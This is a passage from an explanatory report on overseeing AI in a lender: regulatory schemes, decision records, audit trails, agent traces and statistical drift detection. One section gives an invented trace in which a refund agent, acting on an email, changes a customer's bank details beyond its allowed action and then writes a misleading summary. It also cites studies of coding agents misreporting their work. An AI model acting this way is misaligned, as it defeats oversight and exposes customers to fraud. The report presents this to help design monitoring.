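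Canada's rules let software decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Michigan's fraud findings would probably have reached Level III, where the rule would have prevented the agency from issuing any by computer alone. Human decisions might not have protected everyone, since the agency also reversed many findings that involved an investigator.

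| Scheme | Applies to | Main basis for ranking | Generative AI and agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Exposure and purpose | Excluded | No |
| OCC framework | OCC examiners | Consequence, authority handed over, human oversight | Main focus | No |
| State framework | State examiners | Its own risk tiers | Includes generative AI | A resource for examiners |
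| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Impact on people, duration, reversibility | Included when they make or assist decisions about people | Yes, for departments |

The EU's AI Act takes another approach and names high-risk uses in the law itself, including checks on people's creditworthiness.

### The dispute over guidance that doesn't bind

Supervisors won't criticize a US bank just for ignoring SR 26-2. Under an OCC rule, examiners can't cite a bank for failing to follow guidance, though they may refer to guidance as an example of sound practice. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

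Supporters of this arrangement don't want every bank to have to follow procedures designed for the largest. The OCC (2026) announced the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The agency's head has told Congress that new technologies like AI should be open to all banks "rather than a privileged few", according to Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence AI* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026).

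In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) writes that regulators have indicated that generative AI and agents are changing too fast for definitive guidance, but that banks must face the risks anyway. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new rules.

Critics reply that this leaves too much unsettled. The opinion article that asked banks to name a person for each agent says SR 26-2 doesn't establish who governs such systems. It argues that legal, audit, procurement, risk and compliance departments must all revise their assumptions. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had left agents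 out of their guidance that year.

The OCC's framework addressed part of that complaint six weeks later. Examiners may use it, but banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks typically follow such documents closely even though they aren't binding (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*). So a bank may feel pressure to comply without knowing exactly what would satisfy its examiner. Speaking about other OCC changes, a bank lawyer told Banking Dive that examiners' discretion can "cut both ways" and lead to inconsistent treatment.

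The supporters have the better argument about how detailed the rules should be. A fixed rule about agents written in April 2026 might already suit them poorly, and a small bank with one drafting tool doesn't need a large bank's procedures. But the critics are right about ownership. Requiring a bank to list every system that can move money or refuse a customer, and to name a person responsible for each, would take little work and wouldn't depend on how the technology develops.

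## Turning each role's questions into one decision record

The inventory lists the systems the lender runs and who owns each one. To oversee a system, staff also need facts about its individual decisions. People in each role ask for different facts and use their own terms. An engineer may ask for "observability" and a compliance officer for "transparency" when both want to know what data the model received.

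### Start with the choices people can make

It is better to start with the choices each role can make than to ask staff what they want on a dashboard, which tends to produce a long list. For each choice, the lender asks which question it depends on, which measure would answer that question, and how late the answer can come and still be useful. If no possible answer would change what anyone does, the lender can drop the measure.

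The business owner, for instance, can suspend automatic lending. That choice turns on whether the system has started refusing people it would normally approve, and the approval rate for each source of applications gives a rough answer. A short calculation shows how soon the owner needs it:

*hours until the answer must arrive = (tolerable wrong decisions ÷ extra wrong decisions per hour) − hours needed to act*

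The broken credit bureau feed caused 1,500 extra wrong refusals a day, or about 62 an hour. If the owner will tolerate 500 in total, the lender has eight hours from the start of the fault to stop the system. If getting permission and switching it off takes two hours, the warning has to arrive within the first six. A daily report would be too slow, but the lender doesn't need a chart that updates every second.

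People often find it easier to describe what they did last time than to say what they need. The lender could therefore ask people in every role to walk through real incidents, explaining how each problem surfaced and how they found its cause. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in seven focus groups at six organisations.

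Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, provide ready-made interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-aid tool, and interviewed six experts about it, so the evidence for it is still limited. But the method includes the people a system affects, whom companies easily overlook. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners, interviewed ten of them, and found that companies consult stakeholders mainly to increase customer value and comply with rules. Refused applicants never become customers, so the lender would have to make a deliberate effort to consult them.

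For loan decisions, the method might produce this table:

| Role | Choice | Question | Measure | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Suspend automatic lending | Are we refusing people we would normally approve? | Approval rate by source | Hourly |
| Engineers | Block a feed or restore an earlier version | What changed just before the results did? | Missing values per feed; versions in use | Every 15 minutes |
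| Data scientists | Retrain or replace the model | Do borrowers default as often as their scores predicted? | Defaults compared with scores | Monthly, for loans made long before |
| Human reviewers | Override a decision | Do the documents support the data? | Inputs shown beside the documents | For each case reviewed |
| Risk managers | Require action | How much harm builds up each day? | Wrong decisions and money at stake | Daily |
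| Compliance officers | Change a letter or bar an input | Did applicants get the true reason? | Letters compared with recorded reasons | Weekly |
| Internal auditors | Report a control that fails | Do people act on alerts? | Time from alert to action | Quarterly |
| Executives and board | Fund repairs or overrule the owner | Is the harm within the agreed limits? | Limits crossed, and for how long | Monthly, or at once if serious |
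| Applicants | Dispute a refusal | What did the lender believe about me? | Main reason and the data behind it | With the letter |

Only reviewers and applicants look at single cases. The others mostly need counts, but the lender can calculate nearly all of those from the same individual decisions. The auditors also need a log of alerts.

### What organisations store now

Leest and colleagues' focus groups suggest that many organisations couldn't fill in this table. Teams tracked their model's predictions in six of the seven sessions, the resulting actions in four, and outcomes in four. A team recorded the version of its decision policy, the rules that turn a prediction into an action, in only one session. For the lender, that policy is the 6% threshold. If somebody lowered it to 4% by mistake, a team without that record would see refusals rise while the scores stayed the same, and would have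 to ask around to find out why.

Even the team that recorded policy versions did not automatically compare them with its results. It once spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how it ingested source data. Another team took several months to notice that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

More monitoring also has drawbacks. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). The practitioners reported extra work, strain on storage and fatigue from too many alerts.

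Both studies mostly describe the needs of people who build these systems. Of the 37 people in the focus groups, 35 were data scientists or engineers, two were business staff and none worked in compliance or risk. Participants described their own practice, and the researchers did not check these accounts against dashboards or alert settings. The lender would learn more about its risk managers' needs by interviewing them.

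### Where roles misunderstand each other

In two of the focus groups, participants disagreed about what makes a model "correct". Data scientists often call predictions correct if they match the true rate in the population, while business staff look for the number of actions they expected. Suppose weaker applicants start applying to the lender and approvals fall from 60% to 50%. If borrowers still default as often as their scores predicted, a data scientist will say the model is working. The business owner, who planned for 30,000 loans a day and got 25,000, may say it is broken. They can settle the disagreement faster if each says which measure they are using.

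Vocabulary also causes friction between engineers and the people who check their work. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) asked developers what AI tools they wanted, and 14.2% described compliance work as draining. One complained of a security review with a hundred questions, many of which only required fetching data. Another said security staff used terms that meant nothing to developers and never gave them clear steps to follow.

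Clear requests seem to help. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) reports interviews with people who build recommendation systems at large technology companies. The interviewees found legal teams direct and easy to work with, but struggled to communicate with fairness teams, one of which had commented on an outdated design. Legal teams had joined at the prototype stage, while fairness teams usually arrived later. So the lender's compliance officer would do well to get involved early and ask for something specific, such as "store the reason given in each refusal letter", rather than for "explainability".

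One explanation may also have several readers. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a scenario in which a bank explains a loan decision to an ordinary customer, but asked participants to judge the explanation as the bank's legal consultant. A customer probably wants to know what to correct. A lawyer wants to know whether the stated reason is true and sufficient, and a data scientist wants to know how much each input moved the score. The lender can write a version for each reader, provided all three come from the same stored facts.

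### Needs that conflict

Some needs conflict even when everyone understands each other. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination. Many lenders keep data on race and ethnicity away from the people who build models, so that nobody uses it in a model. Some also withhold the results of discrimination tests. One engineer said modellers would learn that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it.

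The separation guards against using race in decisions, but it makes unequal results harder to fix. One lender compromised by giving its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can run the tool, because somebody who ran it 150 times could in effect work out the hidden data. Our invented lender should keep race out of the decision record and store any data it holds for discrimination tests separately. Only the compliance team should be able to link the two.

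Privacy creates a similar conflict. An engineer investigating the comparison-site error wants to see the salaries the system received, while applicants want as few people as possible to see them. Removing names only partly helps. Rao and colleagues cite a warning, made about AI agents, that timestamps and activity details can identify a user even when an ID number reveals nothing.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) recommends storing personal data as hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a value. The same value always gives the same code, and no practical calculation turns the code back into the value. An auditor can therefore check that a salary hasn't been altered without seeing the salary itself. However, anyone could find the salary by hashing every whole number up to a million and looking for a match, unless the lender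 mixes a secret key into the calculation.

Hashes would also have hidden the comparison-site error, which the analyst found by noticing annual salaries of $3,000. The lender would do better to keep the real values in a restricted store and log who opens them. Engineers can usually work from summaries. The median income for each source would have exposed this error without showing them anyone's salary.

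### A filled-in record

The fields of the decision record follow from the table of roles. Here is a record for one applicant whom the lender refused because of the comparison-site error:

| Field | Entry | Mainly needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | Loan application 48213; March 3, 10:42:07 | Everyone |
| Source | Comparison site | Business owner |
| Amount requested | $10,000 | Risk managers |
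| Inputs as received | Annual income $3,000, from the site; existing debt $4,200, from the credit bureau; none missing | Reviewers, engineers |
| Versions | Income feed 12; model 4.1; decision rule 18; letter template 9 | Engineers, auditors |
| Score | 31% chance of default | Data scientists |
| Threshold | 6% | Business owner |
| System's output | Refuse | Data scientists |
| Main reason | Insufficient income | Compliance officers, applicant |
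| Action | Refusal letter sent at 10:43 | Compliance officers |
| Human change | Approved at 16:20 by reviewer R17: "Payslip shows $3,000 a month" | Reviewers, auditors |
| Outcome | Added September 3: first six payments made on time | Data scientists |

The system's output and the action taken need separate fields because a letter can fail to go out. The reviewer's change and the outcome arrive later, so the lender adds them as new entries linked to the original record without editing it.

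Solozobov offers a similar but much more detailed template. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found none that linked the model, the decision rules, the connections between systems, and human oversight in one record. The template requires ten fields for every decision, including whether a person overrode it. Solozobov assessed the template's feasibility from published speed tests of other logging systems, so it still needs a trial at a working lender.

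For most AI models, the record contains the inputs and the output but not the reasoning that connects them. The "main reason" therefore usually comes from a separate method that estimates which inputs mattered most. The lender should also store that method's version, because a different method can produce a different reason for the same refusal.

### What the lender can't reconstruct later

Versions, thresholds and overrides have to be recorded at the time they apply. Suppose the lender lowers its threshold from 6% to 4% on Monday, refuses an applicant with a score of 5% on Wednesday, and raises the threshold back to 6% on Friday. If it stored only the score, a reviewer the following week will compare 5% with the current threshold of 6% and conclude that the system made a mistake.

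A missing model version causes a similar problem. If the lender has replaced the model since Wednesday, running the application again may produce a score of 3%, and nobody can tell whether the model or the data changed the score. The credit bureau may also have updated its file by then, so the record needs the inputs as the lender received them.

When software overwrites the system's decision with the reviewer's, the record of the override is lost. If reviewers check 500 files and correct ten wrong decisions, but the database keeps only the final results, the measured error rate is zero. Solozobov's template avoids this by requiring the original output, the new output, the time of the change, who made it and why. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes a related rule for AI that requires keeping the model's output as evidence and stating separately who or what adopted it, and under which rule.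 If the Michigan records had included such a statement, a witness could hardly have attributed the computer's fraud findings to an examiner.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that many logs contain enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether it was appropriate. If the lender replays the refusal in the table, the same model will read the same $3,000 and refuse again. The replay will match the original decision without revealing that the applicant earns $36,000 a year. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs to know where the income figure came from and what the payslip says.

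A correctly filled-in form doesn't prove much either. According to *Record Sufficiency*, a careful reader can spot standard text pasted into every record, but nobody can detect a falsified record from the record alone. The paper cites research in which some practitioners described falsified records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

The lender can make that harder. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) suggests database permissions that let people add entries but not edit or delete them. Solozobov adds a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone later changes record 100, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 101. A person who controls the whole database could recalculate every later hash, so the lender should also send the latest hash to its outside auditors each day.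 These measures don't detect entries that were false when they were first recorded.

Such records are worth keeping for loan decisions because they let the lender find and repay the people it harmed, and without them it can't show that a disputed refusal was right. Some managers may object that the records take time to set up and could help people sue the lender, and *Record Sufficiency* acknowledges both drawbacks. A spelling correction in meeting notes doesn't need such a record.

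### Recording what an AI agent did

For an AI agent, the lender also needs a trace, a time-ordered list of the agent's steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging every model call, tool call, memory read or write, and choice between paths. The lender should also record the permission the agent used at each step.

Suppose the lender replaces the refund agent's fixed rule with a language model that can also read borrowers' emails. A borrower who has overpaid $250 writes in, and the agent produces this trace:

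| Time | Step | Result | Permission used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Read email | Sender asks for a refund and gives a new account number | Read inbox |
| 14:02:14 | Look up balance | $250 overpaid | Read accounts |
| 14:02:19 | Send $250 | Failed: account closed | Send payments |
| 14:02:25 | Call the model | Next step chosen: use the new account number | None |
| 14:02:27 | Change bank details | Done | Edit customer records |
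| 14:02:31 | Send $250 | Done | Send payments |
| 14:02:33 | Write summary | "Refunded $250 to the account on file" | None |

The summary is literally true, because the agent put the new account on file four seconds before it sent the money. If a fraudster wrote the email, the clerk who reads the summary the next morning has no reason to suspect fraud. The only action the inventory allows this agent is paying the account on file, so software that compares each step in the trace with that entry would flag the change of bank details, or block it if the check ran before each step.

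Research on coding agents, which write and test software, suggests that such omissions are common. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so these figures don't show that the agents misled anyone. But reports on sessions that later needed human correction were no more or less complete than the others, so a reader can't treat an incomplete report as a warning sign. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

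Some of the reports agents give of their own work are false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of failures by AI agents and found that 679 of them, or 10.3%, involved an agent misdescribing its own actions. That is a share of reported failures, not of everything agents do. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. In one, the agent reported fixing a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant to create the tables.

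The problem may be growing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cites research that found inaccurate self-reports to be a frequent kind of misbehaviour whose share had increased over time. The lender could instruct its refund agent to report every obstacle and every change it makes, but it would still need the trace to check whether the agent did so.

In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, five agents each write their own log, so tracing one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. This is much easier if the agents pass along a shared request number. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of another difficulty, which is that two organisations' agents may interpret a field such as "authorised" differently. The lender might use it to mean that a clerk approved a refund,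 while the transfer company uses it to mean only that the bank accepted the payment.

The lender shouldn't rely only on the log that comes with an agent. According to *Soei* (2026), the session logs of commercial coding agents are incomplete, change format without notice and may contain secrets such as passwords. The lender's own payment and customer-record systems can log each request they receive from the agent. Staff can check the trace against those entries, which don't depend on what the agent reports.

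### Storage and retention

The lender's decision records need little storage. If each record takes up 10 kilobytes, 50,000 of them need 500 megabytes a day, or about 180 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop. Traces are larger because they include the text that goes into and out of the model. At 50 kilobytes a step, 400 refunds of seven steps each add 140 megabytes a day. Scanned documents take up the most space. At one megabyte per application, they add 50 gigabytes a day, so the lender should store each scan once and put only a link in the record.

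Keeping complete records is harder for a card network that screens thousands of payments a second. For such cases, Solozobov suggests three levels of detail: a minimal record for every decision, a fuller one for a selection, and a complete one for high-stakes decisions. Sampling saves space but makes it harder to find other people harmed by a fault. If the lender kept inputs for only 1% of applications, it would have them for about 25 of the 2,500 people the broken credit bureau feed affected each day. Loan decisions and refunds are both in Tier 1, and the lender can keep complete records of them.

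How long to keep decision records depends on which question in the table of roles takes the longest to answer. Data scientists can't finish comparing scores with defaults on a three-year loan until three years have passed. The legal minimum may be much shorter, such as the six months that the EU's AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems.

To protect privacy, the lender should delete personal data as soon as nobody needs it, but deleting a record would break the hash chain. Instead, the lender can encrypt each applicant's personal data with a separate key, store only the encrypted version in the record, and destroy the key when the data is due for deletion. The personal data then becomes unreadable, while the rest of the record and the chain stay intact.

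### When a supplier withholds data

The lender can record only what it can see. Workshop participants quoted by Rao and colleagues complained that they couldn't see what outside companies' applications did with their data. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets, but Rao and colleagues also cite legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a supplier can't lawfully share without consent, and a supplier may have promised other customers to keep their data private.

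If the lender buys a fraud score from a supplier that won't disclose its model, the lender can still store exactly what it sent, what came back and when. It can also ask for a version number with every score, which reveals little about how the model works. If the supplier refuses, the lender should record "version not disclosed" so that nobody mistakes the gap for a logging fault.

The lender can also detect some changes by sending the same 200 invented applications to the supplier every morning. If the scores have been identical for months and 60 of them change overnight, the supplier has probably altered something, whether or not it sent a notice. If the system's answers normally vary from one run to the next, the lender has to compare averages instead, which will miss small changes.

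None of this explains why a particular applicant received a high fraud score. If the lender can't get an explanation even when an applicant disputes a refusal, it shouldn't use that score to refuse people automatically. It could use the score to choose which applications a person examines, and then record that person's reasons.

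## How data scientists detect that a system has got worse

The invented lender's decision records fill up in stages. The inputs and score are recorded within seconds, the refusal letter goes out within a minute, and a default may take a year to show. Data scientists can check each of these as it arrives, so they can check the data going into the model long before they can check whether the model was right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that practitioners rely on the early checks even though these correlate only weakly with lost accuracy.

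Here is where four possible faults at the lender would show up:

| Fault | Data quality | Drift in inputs | Drift in outputs | Confirmed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison site sends monthly income as annual | Clear, if the lender has set a minimum plausible income | Clear | Clear | No sign, because refused people have no loan |
| Credit bureau sends blank histories for one bank | Clear | Clear for that bank | Faint | No sign, for the same reason |
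| Someone lowers the threshold from 6% to 4% | No sign | No sign | Approvals fall, scores don't change | No sign, because borrowers default as predicted |
| Recession makes the same kinds of people default more | No sign | Little sign | Little sign | Clear, months later |

### Data quality

Data can go missing, go out of date or change its meaning. Missing data is the easiest to catch. Suppose 2% of credit histories are normally blank. If the credit bureau's feed breaks for one bank's customers, the share of blanks rises to 100% for that bank but only to about 7% overall. An engineer who counts blanks separately for each bank would see this within minutes.

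Out-of-date data is harder to spot because every value looks plausible. If a nightly update fails and the lender scores people on last week's account balances, no field is blank or out of range. The lender can catch this only if it stores the time of the last update beside each value and sets a maximum age.

Data can change meaning, as when the comparison site sent monthly incomes that were read as annual, or when a feed switches from dollars to cents. A rule that holds back annual incomes under $5,000 would have stopped many of the misread salaries.

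These checks can't show whether a plausible value is true, and the size of a data fault doesn't reliably indicate how much damage it does. Leest and colleagues simulated five faults over twelve weeks in a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. In week six, the system failed to find profiles for a substantial share of users. Fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions, and a changed code for payment types did more harm.

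### Drift in inputs, and a test for it

Incomes on the lender's applications can also change without a fault, because different people apply. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a common way to check whether such a change is bigger than chance would produce. For every income level, the data scientist calculates the share of a reference day's applicants who earn that much or less, and the same share for today's applicants. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares.

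With n applicants on each day, chance alone produces a gap above 1.63 × √(2/n) in about one test in 100. For 50,000 applicants on each day, that threshold is about one percentage point. The comparison-site error affects 15% of applicants, so if hardly anyone normally reports less than $10,000, the gap at that level is close to 15 points. If a team tested only 500 applicants from each day, the threshold would be just over ten points.

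With large samples, the test also flags changes that may not matter. At 50,000 applicants a day, it flags a two-point shift that an advertising campaign might cause. The result shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift, but not that the shift affects anyone's loan.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) warns that drift measures can't distinguish a change in the population from a change in how the data describes it. In its example, a new credit provider enters the market and looks up everybody's credit file for its marketing. Each person gains one credit enquiry, so a model that treats recent enquiries as a warning sign scores them all as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. The reverse can happen in a recession, when application forms look the same but applicants are more likely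 to default.

### Drift in outputs and the population stability index

Credit-scoring teams often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide scores, or any input, into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band with the share at an earlier date:

*PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When a band grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative, so every band adds to the total and opposite movements can't cancel out. Suppose the lender uses three risk bands:

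| Risk band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

By the usual convention, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. So 0.063 counts as stable, even though 5,000 more applicants a day now fall in the high-risk band. If the lender approves everyone in the low-risk band, a third of the middle band and nobody in the high-risk band, its approvals drop from 30,000 to 25,000 a day.

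The broken credit bureau feed pushes about 2,000 extra people a day into the high band, but this gives a PSI of only 0.009.

The convention ignores sample size. If nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new cases. For three bands and 50,000 applicants that is 0.00004, so a reading of 0.063 is about 1,500 times the average expected by chance. For ten bands and only 50 applicants it is 0.18, which many teams would treat as a warning. Du Pisanie and colleagues concede that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but they also doubt that significance tests are useful on very large samples. They suggest measuring how far the two distributions overlap, which is easier to interpret. In the example the overlap is 90%, so one applicant in ten has moved. The lender should base its limit on the number of people a shift affects.

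Some teams watch only the average score. That is risky because, as du Pisanie and colleagues note, two inputs can drift in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

### A control chart for the approval rate

Control charts come from factories, where they show whether a machine has moved outside its normal variation. The lender could draw one for its daily approval rate. It would first calculate the average and the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate typically varies from day to day, over a period with no known faults. With an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, the usual limits of three standard deviations either side of the average are 57.6% and 62.4%. Normal variation would take the daily rate outside these limits about once a year.

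The broken feed, which slipped past the lender's alert at 56%, would have crossed the chart's lower limit on the first full day.

Data scientists have to calculate the limits from the variation between real days. If they assumed that the only variation came from chance differences among 50,000 independent applications, they would get a standard deviation of 0.2 points and limits of about 59.3% and 60.7%. Ordinary differences between a Monday and a Saturday would then set off the alarm.

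Small, lasting changes can stay inside the limits for weeks. Suppose the approval rate settles at 59%. A chart that looks at each day separately would take about 25 days on average to flag it. A cumulative-sum chart is quicker because it adds up the daily shortfalls below 60%. It subtracts an allowance of 0.4 points each day and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. At 59%, the total grows by about 0.6 points a day and passes a limit of 4 points in about a week.

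Charts like these work without confirmed outcomes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) describes a drift detector for very large datasets that researchers at American Express built on the same classical method. But these charts only measure change from a reference period, so they won't reveal a fault that was there from the start, as the one in Michigan was.

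### Two hundred tests a day

Suppose the lender runs 200 tests a day, one on each of 40 inputs for each of five sources of applications. At the 1% significance level, each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, so the lender should expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the tests are independent, only about 13% of days will pass without a false alarm, and staff may well stop reading the alerts.

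The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test now raises an alarm only when its p-value is below 0.005%, and the lender gets about four false alarms a year. But the tests also become less sensitive. The gap needed to trigger the KS test rises from 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points for a source with 10,000 applicants a day, which may be acceptable, and from 10 to 15 for a source with 500.

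The lender could instead wait until the same test fails two days in a row. If the days are independent, this cuts false alarms to one every 50 days, but a broken feed would run for an extra day and cause another 1,500 wrong refusals.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms on Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 records. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a fresh batch from the same data, so every alarm was false. With ten bands and a limit of 0.2, PSI behaved much as the arithmetic above suggests:

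| Applicants per batch | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

The KS test raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days. Singh then shifted people's recorded ages by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected up to 90% of the days with drift, and a classifier trained to tell old data from new detected at most 46%. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, found almost nothing at its default settings.

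The PSI result is convincing, but the other results deserve caution. At the 5% level Singh used, a single test should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 separate tests should raise many more. The KS test's 0.4 is therefore too low to predict how many a lender would see. Singh also writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's counts are identical with and without it.

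Combining detectors may catch more drifts, and catch them sooner. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested this on supply-chain forecasts. A detector that waited for forecasts to prove wrong caught 92% of drifts but took 12 days, while a combination of several detectors caught 97.8% in 4.2 days on average. A fair comparison also needs the false alarm rates, because any detector catches more drifts if it raises alarms more often. It also takes much longer to learn whether a loan decision was right than whether a forecast of next week's sales was.

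### Waiting for confirmed outcomes

In banking, default usually means missing three payments within 12 months, according to du Pisanie and colleagues. In their example, a business takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% and checks after a year whether about five have defaulted. With so few customers, anything from one to nine defaults would be unremarkable. The lender makes 30,000 loans a day, so if their predicted default probabilities average 3%, it expects 900 defaults from each day's loans and should rarely see fewer than 840 or more than 960. This makes the check precise, but the lender has to wait a year to do it, and by then it has made nearly 11 million more loans.

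The lender can detect problems sooner by counting how many borrowers miss their first payment, which it knows after a month, and comparing this with earlier loans at the same age. Comparing one-month-old loans with three-year-old ones would make the new loans look far too good. Historical data can mislead in a similar way. Leest and colleagues used loans from the lender LendingClub that had already ended, which included recent loans only if they ended early. They therefore limited how far into the later period their test went.

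Some outcomes are never observed. If 900 of the 30,000 people a lender approves in a day default, the lender still doesn't know how many of the 20,000 it refused would have defaulted. The default rate among all 50,000 applicants could be anything from 1.8%, if every refused person would have repaid, to 41.8%, if none would have. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) calculates optimistic and pessimistic limits of this kind for a model's performance. The lender could narrow the range by lending to a few randomly chosen people it would normally refuse.

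When outcomes arrive, they can show a steady decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud-detection models through four successive periods, during which their F1 scores fell by 24% to 30%. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the fraud and most of its alerts are correct. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the original but also declined. Fraud itself became rarer, which raises the share of alerts that are false, so part of the fall may have happened even if the models had not got worse.

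### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

The easiest way to estimate the default rate is to average the model's own scores, so an average of 3% means that 3% of borrowers are expected to default. This assumes that the scores are still right, which is what the data scientist is trying to find out. In the comparison-site error, the scores were based on misread salaries, so averaging them would reproduce the mistake.

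Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found that the raw confidence scores of image-recognition models tend to overstate how well the models perform. Adjusting the scores using cases with known answers helps, but a single adjustment for all cases can leave large errors for rare categories. Their method adjusts each category separately and combines several measures of confidence. In 6,572 test settings across six image tasks, compared with the best existing methods, it cut the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining objects in images.

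Another approach is to use a second model to estimate the first one's performance. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's biases grow when its data shifts. It measures how closely the model's answers agree with a blend of those answers and a general-purpose model's. The paper reports better estimates than existing methods, though both models can make the same mistakes.

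Importance weighting uses past cases instead. Suppose that 80% of last year's borrowers were employees, of whom 2% defaulted, and 20% were self-employed, of whom 7% defaulted, so 3% defaulted overall. If this year's borrowers are 60% employees and 40% self-employed, the estimated default rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 7% = 4%.

This method works if employees and the self-employed each default as often as before, which may not be true in a recession. It also needs past cases like the new ones, so it is little use for estimating how often students will default if the lender has never lent to any. The data also has to be right. If a fault labels a fifth of borrowers as self-employed when they are employees, the estimate still rises to 4%, although nothing about the borrowers has changed.

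Leest and colleagues measured that last failure on the streaming data. When users' behaviour really changed, importance weighting's estimate of the model's F1 was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had stayed the same. They then deleted the listening activity of a random half of users to imitate a broken data feed. The method classed these users as inactive and likely to leave, and its error rose to 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

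Their remedy is to copy the fault. If 40% of today's records lack an age, they delete the age from 40% of the old records, whose outcomes they know, and run the model on those. Then they apply the weighting, using only the data the fault did not touch. They tried this on 12 public datasets from a benchmark called TableShift, as well as on LendingClub loans and two other datasets, adding simulated faults to each. These are the average errors when data was missing:

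| Method | Error in F1, TableShift | Error in accuracy, LendingClub |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changed | 0.048 | 6.7 points |
| Importance weighting alone | 0.040 | 1.8 points |
| Copy the fault, then weight | 0.026 | 1.5 points |

For F1 on the LendingClub loans, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than using the combined method. The main tests also assumed that the team had correctly identified every fault, and the errors grew when it had not. In the twelve-week simulation, the method missed a sharp deterioration in week eight, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. The lender can use an estimate like this to decide which fault to repair first, but still needs to check it against outcomes later, even when the estimate is reassuring.

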